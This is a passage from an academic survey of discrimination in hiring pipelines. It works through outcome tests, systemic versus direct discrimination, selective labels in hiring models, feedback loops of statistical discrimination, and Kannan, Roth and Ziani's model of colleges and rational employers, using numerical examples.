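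The later stage is probably biased too. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* reviews 12 studies that followed applicants through to the job offer and reports substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview.

### What later performance reveals

Group B's survivors have the higher average type because the screen held them to a higher standard, so they will tend to do better at interview and at work. In this example, their better performance is evidence that the screen treats B badly, though a manager might read it the other way.

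An outcome test applies this reasoning to records by comparing the later results of people from different groups who passed the same stage. It treats better results in one group as a sign that its members faced a stricter standard. The test needs no data on rejected applicants, but it can easily mislead.

Suppose the screen also measures group B less accurately, with a noise variance of 2 instead of 1. With the same markdown, 19% of B now pass. Their average type is 0.82, below the 0.92 for A, so someone comparing averages would infer that the screen favoured B.

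The usual remedy is to compare only marginal candidates, those who just passed, because averages also reflect people far above the bar. An employer that assigns applications at random to strict and lenient recruiters can estimate how marginal candidates do, because only the lenient recruiters pass them. In the original example, marginal candidates have an average type of 0.50 in A and 0.75 in B, which correctly indicates bias against B. With the noisier scores, the average is 0.50 in both groups and the test detects no bias, even though a person of type 1.5 has a 69% chance of passing in A and 50% in B. A marginal test can show whether the screen required the same expected type from everyone, which is a different standard from equal opportunity.

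The measure of performance can also be biased. If supervisors underrate people from B by 0.2 on the scale of type, the difference between 1.11 and 0.92 disappears. An accurate interview also makes the screen's bias harder to detect. Among people hired after the perfectly accurate interview described above, the two groups' average types differ by only about 0.06, although the screen is as biased as before. The test therefore works best on results recorded soon after the stage suspected of bias.

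### Biased records

Bias at one stage may still affect a candidate who passes it, through a rating, a reference or a gap in their employment history. A manager who then treats candidates with equally strong files the same passes the bias on.

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, separate this inherited disadvantage from the manager's own bias. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats people from two groups differently although their files are otherwise the same. Total discrimination is the difference in average results between people from the two groups who started out equally qualified. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that comes from direct discrimination in other decisions. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) makes a similar distinction. It defines ex-post discrimination as treating people differently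 given the same information, and ex-ante discrimination as treating people of the same underlying type differently.

To write the split as a formula, let F_A and F_B be the files that equally qualified people from each group have by the time they reach the manager, and R_A and R_B the rules the manager applies to each group. V(R, F) is the average result of applying rule R to files F. Then

V(R_A, F_A) − V(R_B, F_B) = [V(R_A, F_A) − V(R_B, F_A)] + [V(R_B, F_A) − V(R_B, F_B)].

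The left side is total discrimination. Only the rule changes in the first bracket, which measures direct discrimination. Only the files change in the second, which measures systemic discrimination.

#### Two rounds of job applications

Bohren and colleagues tested this by sending fictitious résumés to entry-level sales vacancies at five large US automotive firms. They varied whether the applicant's name was distinctively white or Black, and whether the résumé listed one previous job in the industry. The design was meant to represent two rounds of hiring, where success in the first provides the experience that helps in the second.

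| Callback rate | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

A conventional audit using experienced applicants would report the 4-point gap, but Black applicants are less likely to have that experience. To estimate how much less likely, Bohren and colleagues counted local vacancies and surveyed 107 hiring managers, who said that callbacks lead to an offer 55% of the time for inexperienced applicants and 71% of the time for experienced ones.

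For a rough calculation from these figures, suppose everyone applies without experience to eight openings, the number in the study's median city, and the employers decide independently. Each application has a 14.1% chance of success for a white applicant and 7.3% for a Black applicant, so 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants get at least one offer. In the second round, the average chance of an offer from each application is then 19.7% for white applicants and 12.7% for Black applicants. If Black applicants had as much experience as white applicants but employers treated them as they do now, their chance would be 15.6%. About 4 points of the total 7-point gap are therefore direct and 3 are systemic.

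The split between direct and systemic discrimination depends on the order of the steps. If Black applicants are given white applicants' treatment first and white applicants' experience second, about 5 points are direct and 2 are systemic. Bohren and colleagues note this and also use the average of the two versions. In a market of median size, they estimate that systemic discrimination makes up nearly half of the total, a higher share than in either of these rough calculations.

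The number of vacancies determines how far a gap in callbacks becomes a gap in experience. Few people from either group get experience when there is one opening, and almost everyone does when there are fifty, so the systemic part is largest in between. Bohren and colleagues suggest directing policy at first jobs in these intermediate markets. Their figures probably overstate the problem for hiring in general, since they chose the firms where an earlier study had found the largest racial gaps in callbacks. They also took the rates at which callbacks become offers from managers' answers rather than from observed hiring.

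#### Recommendation letters

In a second experiment, the biased record was a recommendation letter. Bohren and colleagues had a language model write letters for résumés that were identical except for a male or female name. The letters for men and women differed in how they described leadership and independence. The researchers then showed 296 hiring managers three kinds of application: a male name with a letter written for a man, a female name with that same letter, and a female name with a letter written for a woman.

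The managers rated the first two kinds about equally, so there was little direct discrimination. Changing from the man's letter to the woman's lowered a female candidate's rated chance of advancing by about 27% of a standard deviation, and the proposed wage by about 43%. Nearly all the disadvantage came from the letters. Researchers who studied only how managers respond to a name, or an employer that audited only its managers, would have missed it.

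#### When the manager can correct the record

A manager who knows that the screen subtracts 0.5 from every score in group B can add it back for the candidates who reach them. Bohren and colleagues call this kind of distortion signal inflation, because one group's signals are too high relative to the other's. A manager who corrects for it must treat people with the same recorded score differently by group, and so would appear to discriminate in a conventional audit.

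Missing information is harder to correct. In another experiment, 199 people acting as recruiters each chose between two workers after seeing their gender and test results. A further 501 people acting as hiring managers each considered one worker, and saw the test result only if the recruiter had chosen that worker. The recruiters chose women 36% of the time and men 64%, although women and men had performed equally well.

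| Gap in managers' hiring, men minus women | Workers with high test results | Workers with low test results |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 24 points | 3 points |
| Direct | 15 points | 7 points |
| Systemic | 9 points | −4 points |

Managers hired workers who had no test result less often than those with good results, but more often than those with bad ones. The recruiters' bias therefore hurt able women, whose good results managers didn't see, and slightly helped weaker ones. Adjusting scores could not have fixed this because the managers had no scores for these women. They would have needed to test the women again.

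### Missing outcomes in the training data

Early decisions also determine what a later model can learn. An employer observes how well someone does at interview only if it interviews them, and how well they work only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. It arises in steps:

1. Recruiters read 1,000 applications and interview 50 people.
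2. The employer records which of the 50 it hires. For the other 950, nobody knows what would have happened.
3. A developer trains a model on the 50 known outcomes and uses it to score the next 1,000 applicants.
4. The employer interviews the 50 people with the highest scores, and adds their outcomes to the data.

The model's overestimates are then more likely to be corrected than its underestimates. If it overrates graduates of one college, the employer interviews them, sees them fail and updates the model. If it underrates graduates of another, the employer doesn't interview them, so the error remains.

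Training on survivors doesn't always harm the group that the screen disfavoured. A lot depends on whether the labels record performance or somebody's earlier decision. In the example with marked-down scores, survivors from B with a recorded score of 1.2 have an average type of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for survivors from A with the same score. A model that predicts true performance from the score and the group would learn to add the difference back, but a model that predicts whether the screen would pass someone would learn the markdown. Even with performance labels, the model has to extrapolate to people below the cutoff, because the training data doesn't show how any of them perform.

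The problem also makes it hard to compare an old screen with a new one. If a new model picks someone the recruiters rejected, the records contain no outcome to judge that choice by.

#### Interviewing people in order to learn

One remedy is to interview a small random sample of applicants. Their outcomes represent everyone who applied, so the employer can use them to find which applicants the screen underrates. The drawback is that most of these interviews won't lead to a hire if few applicants are suitable.

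*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used an exploring algorithm, which tries to choose more informative interviews. It ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chance of being hired, called an upper confidence bound. Suppose a model gives two applicants a 10% chance, based on 400 similar past interviewees for the first and 16 for the second. The standard errors are 1.5 and 7.5 percentage points. If the algorithm adds one standard error to each estimate, the applicants score 11.5% and 17.5%, and the second gets the interview. As more people like the second applicant are interviewed, the standard error shrinks, and they keep getting interviews only if they do well.

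Li and colleagues applied this to 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company, from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants and under 5% of hires. The researchers trained their models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and simulated how the models would have screened later applications. They compared the exploring algorithm with a conventional model, which also received new outcomes over time but always picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired.

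| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Applicants selected by either model were much more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. Compared with the recruiters, the conventional model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it. The exploring algorithm's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the conventional model's. A version without access to race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

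Many of the applicants the models chose never had an interview, so Li and colleagues estimated the models' hiring rates from the outcomes of interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This is valid only if the recruiters had no other useful information about the people they picked, which is plausible because they saw little beyond the résumé and never met the applicants. Applicants were also randomly assigned to recruiters, which allowed a further check. Strict recruiters' picks turned out no better than lenient recruiters' picks, so the strict ones did not seem to be spotting talent that the résumés didn't show. Among marginal candidates, those the exploring algorithm rated highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

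The evidence for exploration is therefore fairly strong at this firm, but it concerns one kind of bias. The algorithm learned to predict whom the firm would hire, so if the interviewers were biased against a group, more exploration would have made it reproduce their bias more accurately. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a few of the people hired, but found suggestive evidence that their models predicted these outcomes better than a model of the recruiters' choices did. The study was also a simulation on past records, so the models could update only on people the recruiters had interviewed, while a live system could also have learned about the others.

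### Feedback between hiring rounds

A shortage of hires from one group can persist because the employer learns from the people it hires. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda show in a model that employers who consider only the current vacancy are reluctant to hire minority workers when they have little data about them, so the data remain scarce. Fabris and colleagues describe a similar loop in which later stages affect earlier ones. Managers' evaluations affect who stays in a job, and developers then train the models that source and screen new applicants to predict length of employment.

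Baek and Makhdoumi, in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, work out when such a loop leads to permanent exclusion. In their model, each group's types have mean 0 and variance 1, and the employer sees a signal equal to type plus noise with variance σ². It knows how noisy the signal is, so its best estimate of a person's type is the signal divided by (1 + σ²). It hires everyone whose estimate exceeds a bar τ, which is above the average type. The hiring rate is

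q = 1 − Φ(τ√(1 + σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. More noise lowers the hiring rate, because the employer pulls every estimate closer to the average and fewer people clear the bar. Hiring then determines the noise in the next round:

σ²(next round) = 1 / (P × q)^b,

where P is the size of the group and b sets how quickly hiring improves the employer's judgement.

Take two groups with the same distribution of types, and let τ = 1, P = 15 and b = 1. The employer starts out slightly better at judging group A.

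| Round | Noise variance, A | Hiring rate, A | Noise variance, B | Hiring rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.6% | 3.4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.9% | 3.7 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.4% | 4.4 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 1.9 | 4.3% | 6.8 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5.6% | about 25 | almost 0% |
| Long run | 0.7 | 9.7% | grows without limit | 0% |

The threshold in this example is a noise variance of about 3.1. If a group starts below it, the hiring rate settles at a positive level, and if the group starts above it, the rate falls to zero. Baek and Makhdoumi prove that such a threshold always exists unless the bar is so high that every group ends up with no hires. The threshold is lower for smaller groups. If group A had a size of 12 instead of 15, the threshold would be about 2.0, and the same starting variance of 2.8 would leave the group with no hires.

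The employer in this model has no prejudice and makes the best estimate it can from the information it has, so more careful reasoning at the last stage would not break the loop. The employer needs better information about group B, which it can get by hiring more people from that group or evaluating them more thoroughly, for example with extra interviews.

A brief, large effort works better here than a long, mild one. If the employer hires 2.5% of group B in a single round, the noise variance falls to about 2.7 and hiring then rises without further help. If it hires 2% for ten rounds, the variance stays at 3.3, and hiring collapses once the policy ends. Baek and Makhdoumi show that hiring group B at group A's long-run rate for one round is always enough, provided that group B has a positive long-run rate to reach.

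This conclusion depends on old information losing its value. In the model, only the most recent hires improve the employer's judgement, because jobs change and employees leave. In models where all past data remain useful, such as those of Li and colleagues and of Komiyama and Noda, hiring 100 people at once teaches the employer as much as hiring one in each of 100 rounds. Most employers probably fall between these cases. Baek and Makhdoumi find the same threshold when noise adjusts gradually, but a group above it is completely excluded only if the noise can also grow without limit. If an employer can apply some of what it learns from one group to another, the noise has a ceiling. A group above the threshold then ends up being hired at a low rate instead of not at all, and if the ceiling is below the threshold, every group recovers.

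Baek and Makhdoumi also simulated an employer that, in each round, fits a regression to the results of its latest hires and uses it to choose among 5,000 new applicants. They set the hiring bar so that 30% of applicants would be admitted if the employer knew exactly how applicants' features relate to performance. Every run ended with a hiring rate of either zero or between 20% and 25%, and a larger initial dataset made the higher rate more likely. The runs that ended with no hires did so mainly because of regularization, a common technique that pulls a model's estimates towards zero when data are scarce. A developer who uses regularization to make a hiring model's estimates more cautious can therefore cause the model to reject everyone from a group it has little data on.

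## What happens when the final employer is assumed to be rational?

Economists call an employer rational if it forms correct Bayesian beliefs from all available information and hires whoever is worth more than they cost. Such an employer can correct for a screen that it knows marks one group down, but its final decision can still be unfair. In *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018) analyzed a pipeline that ends with a rational employer. They found that even when the first stage uses unbiased scores and one cutoff for everyone, the employer usually has a reason to set a higher bar for one group, and the first stage can do little to prevent this.

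The first stage of their pipeline is a college, and the second is an employer who recruits its graduates. A hiring screen plays the same role as the college if it removes some applicants and gives the manager a shortlist without the scores.

### The model

The pipeline has five steps:

1. Each student has a type t, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² depend on the student's group. The groups differ in mean, variance or both.
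2. The student takes an exam. The score S is the type plus normal noise with variance 1.
3. The college admits everyone who scores at least β. It may set a different β for each group.
4. Each admitted student gets a grade G, equal to the type plus independent normal noise with variance γ². The college chooses γ², for example by deciding how many assignments to mark, but must use the same value for both groups. Giving no grades is equivalent to an infinite γ².
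5. The employer sees each graduate's group and grade, but not the exam score. It hires the graduate if the expected type, given this information and the fact of admission, is at least the hiring cost C.

The employer has no fixed number of vacancies, so graduates don't compete with each other. To behave as the model requires, it must:

- know the distribution of types in each group
- know the exam's accuracy and the cutoff the college applied to each group
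- know how noisy the grades are
- combine all of this correctly with the individual's grade and group
- care only about expected type minus cost, with no prejudice, aversion to risk or wish for a diverse workforce.

These are strong requirements, and experiments are needed to test whether real employers meet them. The model is meant to show what would happen if they did.

### Why a group-blind exam cutoff is not enough

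Suppose types have mean 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B, and all the variances are 1. The college admits everyone with an exam score of at least 0, and the employer's cost is 1. For these variances, the employer's estimate for a graduate with grade g is

E[T | admitted, g] = (μ + g)/2 + (1/√6) × H((2β − μ − g)/√6),

where H(x) = φ(x)/(1 − Φ(x)), and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. The first term is halfway between the group's mean and the person's grade. The employer pulls each grade towards the group mean because an unusually high grade probably owes something to luck. The second term is a bonus for having passed the exam, which is larger when the group mean and the grade made a pass look unlikely.

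The exam admits 50% of A and 36% of B. The average type of those admitted is 0.56 in A and 0.23 in B, so the exam narrows the difference between the groups from 0.5 to 0.33. Because a difference remains, the employer expects a graduate with a grade of 1.65 to have a type of 1.00 if they are from A but 0.79 if they are from B. It hires graduates from A with grades of at least 1.65 and graduates from B with grades of at least 2.15.

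A student of type 1.5 has a 93% chance of being admitted by the exam in either group. Once admitted, the student has a 44% chance of reaching the required grade in A and a 26% chance in B, so the chance of passing both stages is 41% in A and 24% in B. Overall, the employer hires about 10% of all applicants from A and 2.5% of those from B. If it accepted a grade of 1.65 from everyone, it would hire 4.9% of applicants from B, so requiring a higher grade from B roughly halves the group's hiring rate.

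When the groups have equal variances and face the same exam cutoff, the difference between the grade cutoffs is

(γ²/σ²) × (μ_A − μ_B).

This formula does not include the exam cutoff or the hiring cost, so a more selective college would leave the half-point gap unchanged. More accurate grades would shrink it. If the college averaged four independent grades, reducing γ² to 0.25, the student of type 1.5 would have a 69% chance of a job in A and 61% in B. If γ² were 4, the chances would be 15% and 2%.

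The employer can demand lower grades from a group with a higher variance, although Kannan and colleagues say it will demand higher ones. If B had the same mean as A but a variance of 2, its grade cutoff in the example would be about 1.14, below A's 1.65, because the employer would more readily believe a high grade.

### The two goals

Kannan and colleagues ask whether the college can achieve either of two kinds of fairness through its exam cutoffs and grading.

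Equal opportunity here covers the whole pipeline, so a student's chance of being admitted and then hired must depend only on type. If x(t) is the chance that someone of type t gets into college and g* is the employer's grade cutoff for the group, then

x(t) × [1 − Φ((g* − t)/γ)]

must be the same in both groups for every t.

Irrelevance of group membership requires that the employer make the same decision about two graduates with the same grade, whichever group they come from. This means that g* must be the same in both groups, so the employer has no reason to look at group membership.

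The strong form of irrelevance requires the whole distribution of types among admitted students to be the same in both groups. Every later rational decision-maker would then treat the groups alike, regardless of what it measured or its costs. The conference version (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2019) explains this condition in terms of wages. In a competitive market, employers would pay each graduate a wage equal to their expected type, so the strong form requires that admitted students of the same type expect the same wage in either group. In the example, graduates with a grade of 1.65 would earn 1.00 if they came from A and 0.79 if they came from B.

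Neither goal requires the employer to hire similar shares of each group. Both take the difference in types at the time of the exam as given, although unequal schooling may have caused it. Someone who thinks the pipeline should make up for that disadvantage would want members of B to have a higher chance than others of the same type, a goal Kannan and colleagues do not consider.

### Two cases in which both goals are achievable

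If the exam measured type perfectly, the college could set one cutoff at the highest hiring cost of any employer. Every graduate would then be worth hiring, so employers would ignore both grades and group. With a cutoff of 1 in the example, the college would admit the 16% of A and 7% of B whose type is at least 1, and all of them would get jobs. A student of type 1.5 from either group would be certain of a job. Kannan and colleagues consider this case unrealistic because any evaluation involves some chance.

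In the more practical case, the college gives no grades. The employer then has to treat all graduates from a group alike, and hires all of them if their average type is at least C. That average is

μ + σ²/√(1 + σ²) × H((β − μ)/√(1 + σ²)),

and it rises without limit as the exam cutoff rises. The college can therefore choose a common cutoff high enough for both groups. Admission becomes equivalent to a job, and since everyone of a given type has the same chance of admission, both goals hold.

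In the example, the cutoff has to be about 1.92. At that cutoff, the average type of the graduates is 1.29 in A and 1.00 in B. A student of type 1.5 has a 34% chance of admission in either group, but the college admits only about 9% of A and 4% of B. If some employers had a cost of 1.2, the cutoff would have to rise to about 2.38, and the college would admit about 5% of A and 2% of B.

Employers are worse off because they lose the information in the grades. With groups of equal size, the employer's expected gain per applicant is about a third lower than under the original policy. Students of type 1.5 in A also do worse, with a chance of 34% instead of 41%, while those in B do better.

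#### Withholding grades in practice

Gottlieb and Smetters (2011), in *Grade Non-Disclosure*, report that a majority of the 15 most selective MBA programs had a policy of withholding grades, while none of those ranked 20 to 50 did. Kannan and colleagues note that this pattern fits their result, which holds only for highly selective schools.

The schools' reasons seem to have had little to do with fairness between groups. At most of them, students vote for the policy, and about 95% of students at Wharton usually approved it. Gottlieb and Smetters explain such votes with a model in which employers who can't see grades pay every student a wage equal to the students' average productivity. If a few outstanding students pull the average above the median, most students earn more this way and can also study less. Under plausible wage distributions, this advantage is greatest at selective schools.

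Studies suggest that the policies do hide useful information. Floyd, Tomar and Lee (2024), in *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)*, found that withholding grades weakened the link between a student's grades and the desirability of the employer they joined. It also reduced effort in a given course by about 4.9%. An article about the study, Poets&Quants' *New study explores the role of grades in MBA recruiting* (2022), reports that graduates also stayed about 3.7 months less with their first employer. The researchers take this mainly as a sign of worse matches, but they note that broader skills and networks could also make people move sooner. The admissions model leaves out the effects on effort and job tenure because its students don't choose how hard to work and its employers hire only once.

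Withholding is also less complete than the model requires. Under the Stern Student Government's *Grade Non-disclosure Policy*, MBA students at New York University agree not to reveal their grades until they have a full-time offer. Gottlieb and Smetters point out that schools with such norms usually still identify their best students through awards and honours. Employers can therefore treat the presence or absence of an award as a rough grade. At a cutoff of 1.92, the average graduate from B is only just worth hiring, so the employer would turn down those without an award.

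The employer can also interview graduates itself. If the interview is as accurate as the grades were, the employer requires interview scores of about 0.5 in A and 1.0 in B. A student of type 1.5 then has a 28% chance of being hired in A and 23% in B. A screening vendor can withhold its scores but can't stop the manager from holding interviews, so withholding scores is a solution that transfers poorly to ordinary hiring.

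Withholding information can also harm the applicants it is meant to help. *Ban The Box?* (2022), a theoretical study of hiding potentially sensitive information from employers, finds that hiding it can help or hurt employers, applicants, or both, and in many cases has no effect.

### What a college can achieve for one known employer

If the college reports grades and knows the employer's exact cost, it can always achieve irrelevance of group membership. The proof uses the fact that a stricter exam makes the employer think better of anyone who passed it. The college picks a grade low enough that, without the exam, the employer would not hire anyone with that grade from either group. It then raises each group's exam cutoff until a graduate with that grade is just worth hiring, which gives both groups the same grade cutoff.

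In the example, the college can keep A's exam cutoff at 0 and raise B's to about 1.01, which admits only 14% of B. The employer then requires a grade of 1.65 from every graduate. Its equal treatment of graduates thus depends on the college holding B, the group that was already behind, to a higher standard.

Krishnamurthy and Edlin (2014), in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*, had reached a similar conclusion about test scores. They define a negative stereotype as a worse distribution of scores among a group's admitted students, and show that group-blind admission does not remove it when scores meet a common statistical condition. They checked this condition on scores from the ACT, a US college entrance test, where white students averaged 21.8 and Black students 17.1. Admitting the top 60% regardless of race would still leave a gap of 1.9 points among those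 admitted. Removing the gap would require a higher bar for Black students, which they call clearly unacceptable. They conclude that worries about stereotypes are a poor argument for group-blind admission.

Lowering the exam cutoff for B has the opposite effect on the employer. To admit 50% of each group, the college would set B's cutoff at −0.5. Admission would then reveal less about a graduate from B, so the employer would raise the grade it requires to 2.31. *A Hidden Cost of Affirmative Action* (2021) reports an experiment with a result in the same direction, in which employers were less likely to hire qualified women who had succeeded under affirmative action.

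| Admission policy | Exam cutoffs, A and B | Share admitted, A and B | Grade cutoffs, A and B | Chance of a job at type 1.5, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same exam cutoff | 0 and 0 | 50% and 36% | 1.65 and 2.15 | 41% and 24% |
| Equal admission rates | 0 and −0.5 | 50% and 50% | 1.65 and 2.31 | 41% and 21% |
| Irrelevance of group membership | 0 and 1.01 | 50% and 14% | 1.65 and 1.65 | 41% and 30% |
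| Equal opportunity | 1.94 and 0.50 | 9% and 24% | 0.50 and 1.94 | 28% and 28% |
| High cutoff, no grades | 1.92 and 1.92 | 9% and 4% | none | 34% and 34% |

The stricter exam for B raises a type 1.5 student's chance of getting a job from 24% to 30%, even though it makes admission harder. This is possible only because the employer never sees exam scores. If it did, it would learn nothing more about a graduate from the college's cutoff, and a stricter cutoff could only exclude people.

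Kannan and colleagues prove that, at a single known cost, equal opportunity and irrelevance cannot both hold when the groups have the same variance but different means. If the grade cutoffs are equal, as irrelevance requires, equal opportunity requires equal exam cutoffs too. But with equal exam cutoffs, the employer expects less of group B at any given grade, so the grade cutoffs cannot be equal.

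They also show that, for such groups, equal opportunity on its own is impossible unless the grades are exactly as noisy as the exam and each group's exam cutoff equals the other group's grade cutoff. They conjectured that it would be impossible even then, but the example achieves it. With exam cutoffs of about 1.94 for A and 0.50 for B, the employer sets grade cutoffs of about 0.50 for A and 1.94 for B. Both groups 
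have to clear the same two cutoffs, in opposite orders, on equally accurate tests, so applicants of the same type have the same chance of being hired in either group.

This solution has little practical use because it disappears if the grades become slightly more or less accurate, and it requires the employer to treat graduates with the same grade very differently. It still shows that the choice between the two goals matters, since equal opportunity here requires a lower exam cutoff for B, while irrelevance requires a higher one.

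### Why neither goal survives a range of costs

A college usually sends graduates to many employers, or doesn't know exactly what a hire costs, so Kannan and colleagues treat a range of hiring costs as the main case. They prove that when exams are noisy and grades are informative, no exam cutoffs can achieve either goal for every cost in a range, however narrow.

The proof first shows that the strong form of irrelevance is impossible even for a single employer. In the example, the share of people who are type 4 is about 8 times as high in A as in B, and the share who are type 6 is about 23 times as high. To give both groups of graduates the same mix of types, the college would have to offset these ratios by favoring B over A nearly three times as strongly at type 6 as at type 4. But people of either type almost always pass the exam, so the college admits nearly all of them from both groups.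 Choosing students by lottery would help only if a higher exam score could reduce the chance of admission, which would give students a reason to do badly on purpose.

Ordinary irrelevance cannot hold over a range of costs, because it would imply the strong form, which is impossible. If each employer in that range uses the same grade cutoff for both groups, then the expected type at each grade must be the same in both groups over some range of grades. The rate at which the expected type rises with the grade is the variance of the employer's belief divided by γ², so equal expectations over a range of grades imply equal variances. The same argument applied to the variances gives equal third moments, and so on for every moment, so the two distributions must be identical, as in the strong form.

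Equal opportunity over a range of hiring costs would require the same grade cutoff for both groups at every cost in that range, which is the irrelevance just shown to be impossible. When the hiring cost rises slightly, the graduates who lose a job are those whose grades were just at the cutoff. If the two groups' cutoffs are 1.65 and 2.15, someone of type 3 is about 1.7 times as likely to have a grade near the second cutoff as near the first, and someone of type 6 is about 8 times as likely. This ratio grows without limit as type increases, so the loss can't be equal across the two groups for every type.

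These proofs rule out exact fairness, and they do so by considering extraordinarily able people, who hardly exist. They don't show that the remaining unfairness must be large. If the college uses the exam cutoffs that achieve irrelevance at a cost of 1, employers with other costs respond as follows:

| Hiring cost | Grade cutoff, A | Grade cutoff, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
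| 1.5 | 2.81 | 2.93 |

The two groups' cutoffs differ by only about 0.12 at either end, compared with 0.5 when both groups face the same exam cutoff. The employer with the lower hiring cost is more lenient towards B, whose graduates passed a harder exam, while the one with the higher cost is stricter towards B because very able people are rarer in that group. In the conference version, Kannan and colleagues left open how close a college can get to either goal and what it would have to give up.

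### How far the results depend on the assumptions

#### Unbiased scores

The model assumes that exam scores and grades are right on average for both groups. Suppose instead that the groups have the same distribution of types, with mean 0, and the exam marks everyone in B down by 0.5. Exam scores in B then have exactly the same distribution as in the original example, so nobody could distinguish the two situations from exam scores alone. But the rational response is reversed, and an employer who knows about the markdown requires a grade of 1.65 from A and only 1.44 from B, because graduates from B passed despite it. An employer who mistakes the bias for a real difference requires 2.15 from B. A student of type 1.5 in B has a 44% chance of a job with the first employer and a 22% chance with the second.

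Employers could find out which situation they are in from unbiased grades or later performance. There is some evidence that real exams understate disadvantaged students' ability. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) cites Wightman's study of nearly 25,000 US law students, in which students of colour had much lower admission test scores than white students. Once admitted, the two groups differed too little in their chances of passing the bar exam to justify the gap in admission rates. This comparison covers only admitted students, so it has the same weakness as other outcome tests.

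The bias from repeated testing is easier to remove. Students who can afford to take a test several times and report only their best results have an advantage over equally able students who can't. *Best vs. All* (2021) shows in a model that requiring students to report every score has the same effect as allowing everyone only one attempt. A student's chance of admission then depends only on ability, and the college selects more accurately.

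#### No value added by college

In the model, college sorts students without teaching them anything useful. Suppose instead that it raises the type of every student in B by 0.5 and leaves A unchanged. The college could then lower B's exam cutoff to −0.5, and graduates of both groups would have identical distributions of type. The employer would require a grade of 1.65 from everyone, and would still treat the groups alike if the hiring cost changed. Affirmative action would achieve even the strong form of irrelevance. It is a lot to expect a college to close the whole gap for every student it admits, but closing part of it would reduce the employer's reason to discriminate. If the college raised everyone's type by the same amount, this would only act like a lower hiring cost, and the impossibility results would remain.

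*Pipeline Interventions* (Arunachaleswaran, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models people as passing through layers of opportunities towards a final reward. A planner with a limited budget can change the chances of moving from one layer to the next, which the earlier model treated as fixed.

Teaching and grading can also affect how hard students work. *School-Based Statistical Discrimination* (Bizzotto and Vigier, 2022) studies employers who judge graduates by their school, since schools differ in their students' ability and in the effort they encourage. It finds that the best system separates students roughly by ability, with more lenient grading at the top schools than at the bottom ones.

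#### No wish for diversity

The model's employer hires from B only when the expected type covers the hiring cost. If it also placed an extra value of 0.21 on each hire from B, about a fifth of that cost, and the exam cutoff stayed at the original 0 for everyone, it would use a grade cutoff of 1.65 for both groups. Equal opportunity would then hold, because everyone would face the same two cutoffs. The required bonus rises only slightly with the hiring cost, from about 0.20 at a cost of 0.5 to 0.22 at a cost of 1.5.

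An employer who ignored group membership, on principle or because the law required it, would have the same effect. With groups of equal size, using a single grade cutoff of 1.65 would reduce the employer's expected gain by about 7%, compared with about a third under the policy of withholding grades. The impossibility results therefore apply only to an employer who is free to use group membership and insists on doing so even when it brings little profit. Requiring the employer to interview a certain number of people from B is a different policy, because it leaves the final choice to the employer.

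#### One kind of ability

The conference version adds that the model is also limited because it gives each student one fixed type, while real employers value several talents that change over time. This matters for hiring pipelines because a screen and a manager often look for different things, as in the example of the polished CVs. Kannan and colleagues expect their negative results to persist in more realistic models, but they haven't proved this.

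### Older models of statistical discrimination

The assumption of a rational employer comes from the economics of statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses group membership as evidence about an individual's type. Under taste-based discrimination, by contrast, an employer is willing to give up profit to avoid hiring members of a group. The economist Edmund Phelps published the standard statistical model in 1972. As *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* explains, the employer in this model sees one noisy signal and takes a weighted average of the signal and the group's mean, giving the mean more weight when the signal is noisier. Kannan and colleagues in effect add an earlier selection stage to the model, which is why their formula contains a bonus for admission.

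*Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), a study of college expansion in India, uses Phelps's reasoning. In its model, employers have less reliable information about individual graduates from a disadvantaged group, so they rely more on their beliefs about the group, and a graduate's own signals affect the wage less.

In Phelps's model, each worker earns their expected type, so two groups with the same average type earn the same average wage even if one group's signals are noisier. In the group with noisier signals, workers with good signals earn less and those with bad signals earn more, but the gains and losses cancel out. Aigner and Cain argued in 1977 that this should not count as economic discrimination against the group. Their argument is weaker for hiring decisions, because noisier signals can lower a group's hiring rate, as in Baek and Makhdoumi's feedback loop.

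Kenneth Arrow, another economist, explained in 1973 how groups that start out identical can become different. If employers expect few people in a group to have a skill, the group's members gain less from acquiring it, so fewer of them do. Coate and Loury turned this idea into a model of job assignment in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). Workers first decide whether to pay for training. An employer then sees each worker's test result and assigns them to a demanding job or a simple one.

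Suppose the employer believes that 60% of workers in A and 30% in B have trained, and that trained workers are twice as likely as untrained ones to get a certain test result. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a worker with this result has trained is 75% in A and 46% in B. If the employer loses as much from a wrong assignment as it gains from a right one, it assigns the worker from A to the demanding job but not the worker from B. Workers in B therefore have less reason to train, which can make the employer's belief come true.

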